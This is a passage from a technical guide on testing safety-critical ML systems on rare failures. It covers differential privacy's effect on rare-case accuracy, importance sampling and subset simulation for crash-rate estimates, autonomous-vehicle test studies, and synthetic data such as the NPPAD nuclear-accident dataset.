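A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often about one in a million.

The guarantee conflicts with learning from a rare case. Suppose that, without the record of an unusual mine, training has a 1 percent chance of producing a detector that recognises that mine. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding the record can raise that chance to 2.7 percent at most. Adding ten records of similar mines could raise it far more, because the limit on the increase grows from a factor of e, or about 2.7, to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

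Some federated systems apply the guarantee to each participant instead of each record, so they limit the influence of each participant's data as a whole. All ten failures at the site with 500 records would then count as a single contribution, and the model might learn almost nothing from the site that has most of the failures.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when an algorithm cannot memorise rare examples. Strong differential privacy prevents this memorisation. He treats data as a mixture of many types of case, a few common and most rare. Among the types that appear only once in a data set of n examples, some have a real frequency of about 1/n and will probably turn up again, while others are so rare that they may never recur. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two from one example, so it must memorise both to do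 well on the types that will return. In a numerical example with 50,000 samples, about 17 percent of the samples are the only one of their type. The best possible error rate is about 15 percent, and an algorithm that fits these single samples badly has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

Feldman considers average error, which hardly changes when a model misses a failure much rarer than one in n, so the loss he calculates understates what a safety team could lose. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, reports support from experiments on images and language but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data sets. Memorising also has a drawback. *SoK* (2023) points out that, during training, a mislabelled example looks statistically the same as a useful example of a rare type.

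Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the loss in practice. They trained models to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model correctly read 97 percent of the eights and 99 percent of the twos, which were still plentiful. With differential privacy at an ε of 6.23, accuracy fell to 77 percent on the eights and 98 percent on the twos. A test on only the common digits would have shown almost no change.

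The usual method of private training shrinks any record's update that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise. At the start of ordinary training, updates averaged 12 in length for the eights and less than 3 for the common digits. The private model's limit of 1 would cut an update of length 12 to a twelfth of its size, but one of length 3 only to a third. Each batch of 256 images also contained only two or three eights, too few to stand out from the noise.

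The definition of privacy doesn't itself require such a large loss of accuracy. An ε of 6.23 allows one record to change a probability by a factor of about 500, and there were 500 eights. This suggests that better training methods could recover some of the accuracy. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the remedy described earlier, counting each failure many times, doesn't combine directly with this method, because it would let one record exceed the limit on its influence.

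Differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, but it doesn't always. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on common classes and 68 on the rare one, but also two data sets on which the minority did not always lose more. The model, the privacy method and the complexity of each group's data also seem to affect the loss. A team therefore needs to measure recall on its rare cases with and without differential privacy.

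Differential privacy also affects test results, because it commonly protects a count by adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε. Suppose a detector finds all 299 targets in a test, which supports a recall of 99 percent. With an ε of 1, noise would lower a count by three or more about 2.5 percent of the time, so there might have been three misses even if the published count is zero. Three misses in 299 would support a recall of only about 97.4 percent. The noise matters less when there are more misses, but a safety test should have very few.

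### The same conflict in synthetic data

Training a generator on secret records and releasing artificial ones does not reliably avoid these problems. If the generator has memorised the only mine of its type, it may reproduce that mine and reveal the secret. If the holder trains it with strong differential privacy, the holder can generate any number of examples without weakening the guarantee, but the generator will have learned little about that mine, and generating more examples won't add the missing information.

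Researchers disagree about how well synthetic data can balance privacy and usefulness. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, concluded that it balanced the two no better than older ways of anonymising records. *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (2024) argues that their test was too narrow to support such a general conclusion. A good balance on average is little help with rare failures, because the unusual records are both the most worth learning from and the easiest to recognise.

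### Choosing a method

With classified data, the secret is often something many records share, such as the shape of a mine or the conditions in which a detector misses it. Differential privacy is a poor fit because it is designed to hide individual records while preserving common patterns. It is usually best to start with federated evaluation on a disconnected computer in the data holder's building, with officials reviewing the results before release. They may release only a pass or fail against a threshold fixed in advance. Training is harder to arrange because the trained model may reveal enough about the records to become classified too.

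Companies are often willing to publish an industry total but want to hide their own figures from competitors. Secure aggregation suits them if enough companies take part, and an enclave helps if the model is also a trade secret. Differential privacy for individual records would not hide that one company's product fails more often than another's. Applying it to each company's entire dataset would hide this, but might lose the lessons from whichever company had the most failures.

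Differential privacy is best suited to personal data, where the aim is to learn about a disease without exposing any patient. It works well when many patients have the condition. If only a few do, a hospital may do better to ask permission to use their scans without added noise and limit who can use the resulting model, or to reserve the scans for federated evaluation. Karargyris and colleagues note that technical safeguards don't replace legal obligations, and that hospitals often need several months to agree on sharing data. They hope that standard terms for federated evaluation will speed up these agreements.

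## Use simulation to find failures and estimate how often they occur

Teams use simulators to find failures, so that engineers can fix them, and to estimate how often failures will happen in service. These tasks need different methods because a search should focus on situations where failures are likely, while an estimate has to account for how often the system will encounter each situation. Both tasks depend on the simulator resembling reality, which the team has to check separately.

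### Searching for failures

Zhou (2025) used pure search in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, starting from 143 real crashes in a Chinese database. Zhou described the most common type, a rear-end crash, by four numbers: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the front car brakes. Dividing each number into steps gave 60,480 versions of the situation. Baidu's Apollo driving software controlled the rear car. The search repeatedly changed some of the numbers, ran the new version and moved to it if it was more dangerous. It sometimes accepted a safer version to avoid getting stuck near one group of crashes. The search found 96.83 percent of the versions that end in a crash.

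This is useful to an engineer who wants to know where Apollo fails, but it doesn't show how often Apollo would crash. The coverage figure counts every version once, however often drivers meet it. The share of test runs that end in a crash doesn't estimate the real crash rate, because the search is designed to increase that share. If a search finds 500 different crashes in 1,000 runs, those 500 situations might together make up one in a thousand real encounters or one in ten million, and the search results would look the same. Ray and Thakkar point out that a search that finds no failures doesn't give a rate either.

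### What plain random simulation costs

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw situations with their real frequencies, run them all and count the failures. If P is the probability of failure and n the number of independent runs, the standard error as a fraction of P is

√((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP)

An error of 10 percent therefore requires nP = 100, or about 100 observed failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. At one run a second, a single computer would need more than three years.

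By the 3/n rule, three million runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below one in a million, but a system with a true rate of one in a million would probably fail at least once in that many runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then reweighting the results to real frequencies. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting situation x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

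P = Σ p(x) f(x)

Now suppose the testers choose situations with different probabilities, q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

This is the average of w(x) f(x) over situations drawn from q, where the weight w(x) is p(x)/q(x). The testers can therefore estimate P from n runs as

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

Suppose a car always hits a cyclist who emerges from behind a van, which happens in one encounter in a million, and never crashes otherwise. If the testers use this situation in half their runs, each crash has a weight of 0.000002. They then need 100 runs instead of 100 million to estimate the crash rate with an error of 10 percent.

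The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a load falls off a lorry, which happens in nine encounters in a million, but the testers don't know this. They simulate the cyclist in half of their 10,000 runs and draw encounters for the other half at their real frequencies.

| Situation | Real frequency | Frequency in the test | Weight | Expected number in 10,000 runs |
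|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist behind a van | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 | 5,000 |
| Load falling off a lorry | 9 in a million | 4.5 in a million | 2 | 0.045 |

The true failure rate is ten in a million, but about 96 percent of such tests will include no falling load and will give an estimate of one in a million, with a standard error of about 1 percent. That estimate would look precise but be ten times too low, and repeating the test would probably give the same answer. In most of the remaining tests, a single falling load would raise the estimate to about 200 in a million, 20 times too high. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average, but hardly any single test gives an estimate close to the true rate.

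### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events and multiplies their conditional probabilities, as the nuclear precursor analyses do. Unlike those analyses, it uses a simulator, which can produce as many cases as the testers need at each step.

For example, testers might run 1,000 random encounters and record how close the car came to another road user in each. The closest 100 set the first threshold, which a random encounter passes with a probability of 0.1. The testers then make small random changes to those 100 encounters to produce 1,000 new ones, keeping only changes that stay beyond the threshold and accepting them at a rate that preserves the real frequencies. The closest 100 of the new encounters set a second threshold, and so on. If the sixth threshold is a collision, then

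P = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

At each level, the squared relative error is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. The sum over six independent levels is 0.054, and its square root gives an overall relative error of about 23 percent. Plain sampling would need about 19 million runs to reach the same error, compared with 6,000 here.

The real error is larger, because each new encounter is an altered copy of an earlier one. If 1,000 such runs contained as much information as 250 independent ones, the error would double to about 46 percent.

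The method also needs a measurement that gets steadily worse on the way to failure. Distance works well for a car that brakes a little too late. It may not work for a software fault that occurs only when two cars are in a particular position, because encounters close to that position may look safe. The 100 encounters kept at the first level could then all lead away from the fault, and the final estimate would omit it. Ray and Thakkar, who call the general approach multilevel splitting, point out that such methods usually report an estimate or an approximate confidence interval. A safety claim needs a bound that holds for the number of runs actually done.

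### Finding the boundary and certifying the rate

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for importance sampling. The method begins with a set of starting conditions, such as speeds and distances, from which a simplified model predicts that a system will stay safe. It then uses a more detailed simulator to estimate how often that prediction is wrong.

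To find the failures, the researchers train a surrogate model, a statistical model that approximates the simulator but takes less compute to run. They use a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of an untried run from the results of similar runs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They usually choose the next run where the prediction is uncertain and close to the boundary between success and failure. They start some runs from random points in case there are failures elsewhere. They then draw a simple shape around the predicted failures.

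For the measurement itself, they draw a fraction α of the runs from inside that shape and the rest from the ordinary distribution. This mixture ensures that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). After N runs, with probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is no higher than

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + [7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))] × 1/(1 − α)

Here Z is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures too rare to have appeared in the test.

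In the example of the cyclist and the lorry, this bound would usually be about 1,700 in a million at 95 percent confidence. That is far above the true rate of ten in a million, but unlike the estimate of one in a million, it isn't misleading. It is also much looser than the bound from ordinary runs would have been. If the testers had done 10,000 of those without a failure, the 3/n rule would have given a bound of 300 in a million.

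Dietrich and colleagues first tried the method on a cruise-control system that has to brake behind another car. Their simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, typical of a hard stop, while the detailed model allowed only 3. The failures lay in a narrow strip at the edge of the supposedly safe set. They estimated the true failure rate at 0.00845 from a hundred million runs with plain sampling. Using ten times as many runs reduced the gap between the bound and the true rate to about a tenth of its size with importance sampling, compared with about a third with plain sampling.

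This advantage can't last. As long as some runs come from the ordinary distribution, the weighted results will vary, so the square-root term eventually dominates and the bound improves no faster than with plain sampling. The failure rate also treats all starting conditions in the set as equally likely, so it isn't the share of real journeys that would end in a crash.

The second test used a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, which had to stay within a range of heights. Its state consists of 12 numbers, compared with a few for cruise control. The surrogate missed some of the failures. After a million runs, the bound on the failure rate at 99.9999 percent confidence was 0.0138 with importance sampling and 0.0143 with plain sampling. Importance sampling came closer to the true rate of about 0.0137, but the plain bound was already within about 4 percent of it.

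Both systems failed about once in a hundred runs, which is far more often than a safety-critical system should. The last term of the bound is always at least 8.6/N at 95 percent confidence, so certifying a much rarer failure rate, such as one in a million, takes more than 8.6 million runs, however good the surrogate is. The team needs those runs because the system may still fail where the surrogate predicts it won't.

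Testers also have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they watch the bound and stop as soon as it looks good enough, they will be wrong more often than the stated confidence implies. Ray and Thakkar avoid this by using bounds that remain valid no matter when testers stop, though these require somewhat more runs.

### Proving most situations safe

The tool by Ray and Thakkar, described earlier, saves runs by sampling only the inputs on which it can't prove that a program behaves correctly. If these unproved inputs make up a share w of real use, and the team wants to show that the failure rate is at most τ, it needs

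3w/τ

runs without a failure, instead of 3/τ. For a target of one failure in a billion, Ray and Thakkar calculate that the usual three billion runs fall to three million if one input in a thousand remains unproved, and to 3,000 if one in a million does. If the unproved share is itself below one in a billion, no runs are needed. These figures come from the formula rather than an experiment.

In tests on 126 programs from a public collection, the tool proved enough about 59 of them to calculate their exact failure rates. When failures were more common than about one in a hundred, plain sampling needed fewer runs than the tool did.

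The result is only as accurate as the estimate of w. Suppose a team believes that unproved situations make up one in a million journeys, and it completes 3,000 runs in them without a failure. If the true figure is ten in a million, the test supports a failure rate of one in 100 million, not one in a billion. Ray and Thakkar leave uncertainty about these frequencies to future work.

Engineers might prove that a driverless car's braking software stops the car in time whenever the sensors measure distance correctly. They could then focus the simulation runs on sensor errors, which are much harder to cover with a proof.

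### From aircraft encounters to simulated traffic

Aviation developed some of these methods before the car industry did. An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. Engineers fit the model to radar recordings, then use it to generate any number of new encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, built such models, and engineers used them to develop and test ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and advise them how to avoid it. Testers simulate the same encounters with and without the system and compare how often the aircraft nearly collide.

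Most of these encounters are still harmless, so researchers added importance sampling. Dietrich and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Kim and Kochenderfer on using the cross-entropy method to improve estimates of aircraft collision risk. The method runs a batch of encounters, shifts the test distribution toward the worst ones, and repeats.

Road traffic is harder to simulate because a journey involves many vehicles that react to one another. The weight of a whole journey is the product of the weights at every moment when the testers changed the odds. Suppose a driver has a one in 10,000 chance of cutting in at some moment, and the simulator raises it to one in ten. The weight for that moment is 0.001 if the driver cuts in and about 1.11 if not. If the simulator does this at 50 moments in a journey and the driver never cuts in, the journey's weight is about 193. A crash late in such a journey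 could outweigh the rest of the estimate.

In 2023 Feng and colleagues addressed the problem with dense reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding the results the researchers want. The dense version trains only on moments that affect safety. The simulated vehicles can then drive normally most of the time and change their behaviour only when doing so might affect safety.

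*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Feng co-wrote, sets out a test for driverless cars based on this work. At each step, the simulator calculates two probabilities for every possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle: that a human driver would make it, and that it would cause a crash. It multiplies the two, adds up the results for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total. The simulator then makes that vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally.

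The simulated drivers also make mistakes. For example, each has a small chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. Liu and colleagues adjusted how often these mistakes occurred until the simulated crashes matched crash records. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data, but the adjustment accounts for at least part of this agreement.

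### A thousand times the human crash rate

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). The laps took 936 hours on several cloud servers. At that pace, plain simulation of 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

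Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. The estimate leaves out errors in recognising other road users, because the researchers gave Autoware their exact positions.

Autoware was an easy case for the method because it crashed often. At its crash rate, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, enough to estimate the rate with an error of 10 percent. For a car as safe as a human driver, that would take about 33 million miles. The method would be more useful for the safer car, but an accurate estimate for Autoware doesn't show that the method would also be accurate when crashes are rare.

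The simulation did find faults that Autoware's developers could act on. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed list of tests could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

The researchers also used a fixed list, which tested 14 driving skills in easy and difficult versions. An earlier report, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, gave the same crash rate and also found that Autoware passed six of the 14. But they weren't the same six. Four of the verdicts changed:

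| Skill | 2025 result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | Failed 14 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Respond to a car drifting into the lane from alongside | Failed 7 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 cases |
| Turn left across traffic | Passed all 53 cases | Failed, with crashes in 2.6% of runs |
| Merge into a roundabout | Passed all 40 cases | Failed, with crashes in 6.7% of runs |

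A single crash in any run is enough to fail a skill, so the result can depend on a few difficult cases. The researchers changed the number of cases for three of these skills, which may explain some of the differences, but the roundabout test had 40 cases both times. Anyone who relies on a result like "six out of 14" should ask how the testers chose the cases and whether the same skills pass when they repeat the test.

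The group also tried two of the skills on a real track with a Tesla, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would only show that its failure rate was below about 26 percent.

### When the crash is the other driver's fault

If the other vehicles in a simulation can do anything, they can make almost any car under test crash. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most tests using dangerous scenarios ignore what the car can physically do, and so reject cars for failing impossible tasks. They cite earlier studies in which other vehicles were responsible for 151 of the 192 crashes produced by one testing tool, AV-Fuzzer, 10 of the 31 produced by another tool, DriveFuzz, and all 1,109 that occurred when the other vehicles started from random positions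 and drove at constant speed.

This criticism applies mainly to searches, which count every crash equally. Engineers could spend months trying to prevent crashes that no car could avoid, or make the car so cautious that others rear-end it. Importance sampling is less vulnerable, because a manoeuvre that no human driver would make has zero real probability and therefore zero weight. Unavoidable crashes that do happen in real traffic should stay in the estimate if the team compares it with the human crash rate, which also includes them. Both points depend on an accurate model of how people drive.

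Li and colleagues would test only situations in which the other vehicles have priority and obey the rules of the road. The car under test then has to give way, so it is responsible for a crash if it had room to stop. This makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out the reckless drivers that real cars meet. In several simulated crashes, Autoware was already on a roundabout and had priority, but another car failed to give way. Autoware reacted only once the other car was in its path. Liu and colleagues accept that Autoware had the right of way but still count this as a weakness, because it should have been more careful when the other driver showed no sign of stopping.

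Another way to assign responsibility is to check whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, using a UN regulation's model of how a careful and competent driver would react and brake. They train a simulated vehicle to cause crashes, then replay each encounter with the careful driver in place of the system under test. If the careful driver avoids the crash, they attribute the original crash to the system.

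In city traffic, the careful driver would have avoided 88.7 percent of the crashes, about twice the share for the best earlier method in the comparison. Two other models of a careful driver would have avoided 79.7 and 97.1 percent. All three would have avoided 73.8 percent of the crashes, and none would have avoided 2.2 percent. For the remaining 24 percent, whether the system was to blame depends on which model the team chooses, so it should choose one before it sees the results.

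The share fell to 57.5 percent on roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because the careful driver responds by braking, which resolves fewer conflicts on a curve. A real driver might steer away, so some crashes labelled unavoidable may have been avoidable. The percentages describe only the crashes the method generated, so they can't be used to estimate how often the system would crash in service.

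Testers commonly assume that a car that handles a difficult situation will also handle an easier version of it. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most did not behave consistently enough to justify assumptions of this kind. This inconsistency is a problem for several methods in this section. The 14-skill test relies on the assumption that a car that passes one case is unlikely to fail similar ones, and a Gaussian process predicts each result from those of similar cases. If a car brakes for a pedestrian 15 metres away but not for one 20 metres away, both methods could miss the failure. A team can partly guard against this by including easy cases in its tests and by running some cases at random, even where the surrogate predicts that the car is safe.

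## Generate synthetic examples of the rare event

A simulator built to test driving software can also produce data. If a team saves the simulated camera footage of a crash, it has images already labelled with the position of every car. Teams can also get synthetic examples from generative models, or from real equipment with artificial faults. Any of these methods can easily produce thousands of convincing examples that lack whatever makes the real event dangerous, so the team should first decide which features of the event the examples must reproduce accurately.

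### Specify the examples before making them

For the seabed detector, the mine's shape and acoustic shadow must be accurate because they help to distinguish it from a rock. The seabed type, distance and burial depth can vary within the ranges the ship will meet. The team also has to remove unintended clues to the correct answer. For example, if all the mines are synthetic and all the clutter is real, a detector can score well just by telling synthetic images from real ones. Making some of the clutter with the same tool helps to prevent this.

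*Structured validation of AI-based systems by virtual testing in simulated test scenarios* (Dahmen, Osterloh and Roßmann, 2023) specifies test scenarios in three stages. An abstract scenario lists the objects, their behaviour and the parameters that can vary. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range and sets rules that link the parameters. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value.

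Dahmen and colleagues apply this to a system that drives a car in traffic jams. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous event is another car cutting in. The logical scenario might allow speeds up to 60 km/h and gaps of 2 to 20 metres, and require the car behind to be faster. In one concrete scenario, the cars might travel at 40 and 25 km/h with a gap of 6 metres, so they would collide in about 1.4 seconds if neither changed speed. Dahmen and colleagues run a grid of concrete scenarios, measure how critical each one is, and generate more in the regions that look dangerous.

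The specification also depends on whether the examples will train a system or test it. Training examples can be more varied than reality, and even slightly unrealistic, if they improve the system's performance on real cases. Test examples have to be possible and correctly labelled, because a sound system may fail on impossible or mislabelled ones. The team should avoid training and testing on the output of the same generator, since a detector can learn quirks of the generator that raise its test score but don't help it on real cases.

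### Simulated physics and rendered scenes

The four main ways to make examples need different kinds of real data and tend to introduce different errors.

| Method | Real data needed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulation | Dimensions and properties of the system, plus some real events to check against | Missing physics, readings that are too clean |
| Rendered scenes | Shapes, materials, lighting and camera characteristics | Unrealistic light and surfaces, too few kinds of object |
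| Generative model | Examples of the event, or many related examples and a few of the event | Too many typical cases, invented details, wrong labels |
| Fault injection | A working system, plus records of how its parts fail | Faults that are too simple, unrealistic timing or combinations |

A physics simulator calculates how a system changes over time. For a reactor, it uses equations such as the conservation of mass and energy to work out how much water and heat flow during a short time step, updates the pressures and temperatures, and repeats. To simulate an accident, the user introduces a fault, such as a hole in a pipe. This works even if no such pipe has ever burst, which makes simulators attractive for events with no real examples.

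Simulators usually sacrifice some detail for speed. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* used the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's compact simulator, which generates a lot of data quickly but is a simplified one-dimensional model and can't reproduce every accident phenomenon. More detailed programs can be very slow. Stakhanova and Dressner (2025), in *ASSAS*, describe a project to speed up one of them, partly by replacing sections of the reactor model with machine-learned substitutes. A substitute trained on the slow program's output will reproduce that program's errors and add some of its own.

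Rendering software uses three-dimensional models of objects, their surfaces and the lights around them to calculate the image a camera would record. It can label the image automatically because it placed every object. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) cites researchers who used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to make extra images of street objects with few real examples, such as fire hydrants. The extra images improved detection in real photographs.

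Liu and David warn that simulators often leave out small effects such as friction, sensor delays and changes in light, and that adding artificial noise rarely reproduces the full complexity of real operation. One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the lighting, textures and poses so widely that the model can't rely on any particular version of them. In one experiment they describe, detectors trained this way did better than those trained on real data alone. This remedy is useful only for training. A pedestrian with a chequerboard texture may help a detector learn about shape, but failure to detect one is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on a real street.

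### Seventeen nuclear accidents from a desktop computer

Researchers developing AI to diagnose nuclear accidents have almost no real accidents to work with. For years they trained their programs on private simulated data, so nobody could compare the results properly. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2022) released a public simulated dataset called NPPAD, described in *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants*. They made it with PCTRAN, a reactor simulator that runs on an ordinary computer.

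NPPAD contains 1,217 simulated runs (about 15.1 gigabytes) of normal operation and 17 types of accident at a pressurised water reactor, the most common kind of nuclear reactor. The accidents include burst coolant pipes, a loss of power and a failure to shut the reactor down. Twelve of the types vary in severity, such as by the size of the hole in a pipe. The runs last about 4,000 seconds on average and record the state of the plant every ten seconds, including temperatures, pressures and flows. A separate file records radioactive material, and a text log lists what the plant's subsystems did.

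Developers can use NPPAD to train a program to recognise accidents from plant readings, or to compare several programs on the same cases. High scores on these cases are weak evidence of how a program would perform in a real plant, partly because of how Qi and colleagues designed the runs. All the accidents start 20 seconds into a run at full power, so a program could simply learn to raise the alarm at 20 seconds. The readings are also ten seconds apart, which is too coarse to test how a program responds in the first few seconds of an accident.

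A more serious omission is that no run combines an accident with a failure of the systems meant to limit it. Qi and colleagues left out such runs because there are too many combinations to cover. But whether an accident damages the core depends on those systems. The precursor at Catawba was dangerous because a breaker failed after the plant had lost its outside power. A program could recognise all 17 accidents in NPPAD and still misread a combination like this.

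Splitting the runs at random would also put near-copies in both the training and test sets, because a run with a 38 cm² hole in a pipe looks much like runs with 37 and 39 cm² holes. Keeping a whole range of hole sizes out of the training set would make the test harder and more informative.

It is also unclear how closely PCTRAN resembles a real plant. Qi and colleagues compared it with the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 and concluded that the match validated the reliability and quality of the data. That conclusion seems too strong. The accident had damaged the plant's instruments, leaving only a few measurements of water level and pressure to compare, and the simulation relied on assumed conditions. Unit 1 was also a boiling water reactor, a different type from the one in NPPAD. For two other simulated events, Qi and colleagues checked only that the results followed the expected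 physics. PCTRAN is also widely used for teaching, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *PCTRAN Generic Pressurized Water Reactor Simulator Exercise Handbook* (2019) is part of the agency's education and training programme. A simulator can teach operators how an accident unfolds without reproducing the exact readings at a particular plant.

Real readings contain complications that simulated ones may lack. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants*, tested five detectors on six accidents simulated with PCTRAN and on a real emergency shutdown of a plant's main pump. Three of the detectors flagged every abnormal reading in the simulated accidents, but only 77 to 87 percent of those in the real event. The comparison is rough because the events were different, and because the researchers trained the detectors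 separately on each kind of data and delayed ten of the real signals by about 200 seconds. They added the delays to exaggerate a feature of real plants, where a distant temperature sensor may respond minutes after a nearby one. The simulated data had few such delays. To learn whether a detector trained on NPPAD would work at a plant, someone would have to run it on that plant's readings.

### Synthetic accidents in VANTAGE-Bench

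Test sets for general-purpose AI models also include synthetic accidents. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) uses footage from fixed cameras, such as those above roads and in warehouses, to test models that answer questions about images and video. Footage of severe collisions and industrial accidents is rare, and privacy rules restrict much of what exists. For two of the eight tasks, answering questions about a video and identifying when an event began and ended, about 20 percent of the material is therefore synthetic video from NVIDIA's driving simulator. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and simulation software.

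This is a sensible way to include events that would otherwise be missing from the test, but it makes a combined score hard to interpret. With one question in five on synthetic video, a model that answered 80 percent of questions correctly on real video and only 30 percent on synthetic video would still score 70 percent overall. A user who cares about severe accidents needs separate scores for real and synthetic video.

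Even with separate scores, if the severe accidents are synthetic and the ordinary events are real, a model may do badly on the accidents because they are severe or because the video looks artificial. Adding ordinary events from the same simulator would help to show which. If the model handles those well, the rendering is probably not causing the errors. NVIDIA also develops Cosmos, one of the model families in the test, so it would be useful to know whether any Cosmos model was trained on video from the same simulator.

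The benchmark is difficult. None of the 17 models Bhat and colleagues tested averaged more than 55.7 percent overlap between the times it gave for an event and the correct times. These averages combine real and synthetic video, so they can't be used to estimate how well models identify when real accidents happen.

### Injecting faults into a working system

Fault injection makes part of a working system fail on purpose. *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis* (Abboush, Knieke and Rausch, 2026) applies it to a petrol engine's controller using hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects a physical controller to a computer that simulates the rest of the car. The simulation runs in real time, so the controller has to react as quickly as it would on the road.

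Abboush and colleagues altered the signals that pass between the controller and the simulated car, without changing the software on either side. Suppose the driver is pressing the accelerator 20 percent of the way down. An offset fault might make the sensor report 30 percent, a drift fault would make the error grow over time, and a stuck-at fault would keep the reading at 20 percent even if the driver released the pedal. The researchers injected nine types of fault, and 15 combinations of them, into the signals for pedal position and engine speed. Some faults were temporary and others permanent. They simulated both motorway and city driving, and recorded six measurements every hundredth of a second.

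The main advantage of this method is that the controller's response is real, even though the fault and the car are artificial. The team also knows exactly when each fault began, which is often unclear in records of real breakdowns. The data can train a program to detect a fault and identify its cause.

The engineers still have to think of the faults to inject. Nine types can form 36 pairs, so the 15 combinations cover fewer than half of them. The effect of each pair also depends on when the faults begin and how long they last. A worn sensor might drift only when the engine is hot and cut out when the car hits a bump, which is harder to imitate than a fixed offset. Repair records can suggest realistic faults and how often they occur. But injecting sensor faults won't reveal failures in which every part works as designed, such as a camera system that doesn't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual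 coat.

### Generative models

A generative model learns to imitate examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) surveys the use of these models for rare events such as floods and market crashes.

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to turn random numbers into images that the discriminator classifies as real. A common problem is mode collapse, in which the generator mostly produces the few kinds of image that get past the discriminator. For example, a generator trained on five kinds of mine might produce only two.

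A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developers add noise to a real image x in many small steps:

xₜ = √(1 − β) × xₜ₋₁ + √β × noise

The small number β sets how much noise each step adds. After enough steps, only noise remains. The model learns to predict the noise so that it can undo each step. It can then start from pure noise and work backwards to a new image. Gu and colleagues describe diffusion models as more stable to train and free from mode collapse, but slow, because each example may take hundreds or thousands of steps.

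Generative models also tend to produce typical cases, which is a particular problem for safety work. Gu and colleagues say that adversarial networks and some other generators concentrate on the centre of the data and represent extremes poorly. Part of the reason is that they start from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, where a value more than five standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 3.5 million draws. The generator is therefore rarely trained on extreme inputs. One method in the survey, HTGAN, uses a distribution in which extreme values are much more common.

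Another method, ExGAN, fits the extreme value formula that road safety researchers use to extrapolate from near misses, then generates examples as extreme as the user specifies, such as a rainstorm worse than any in its data. But even 50 near misses were too few to estimate the formula's shape parameter well, so with ten cases the severity of the generated examples would be mostly assumed.

### What a generator can learn from ten cases

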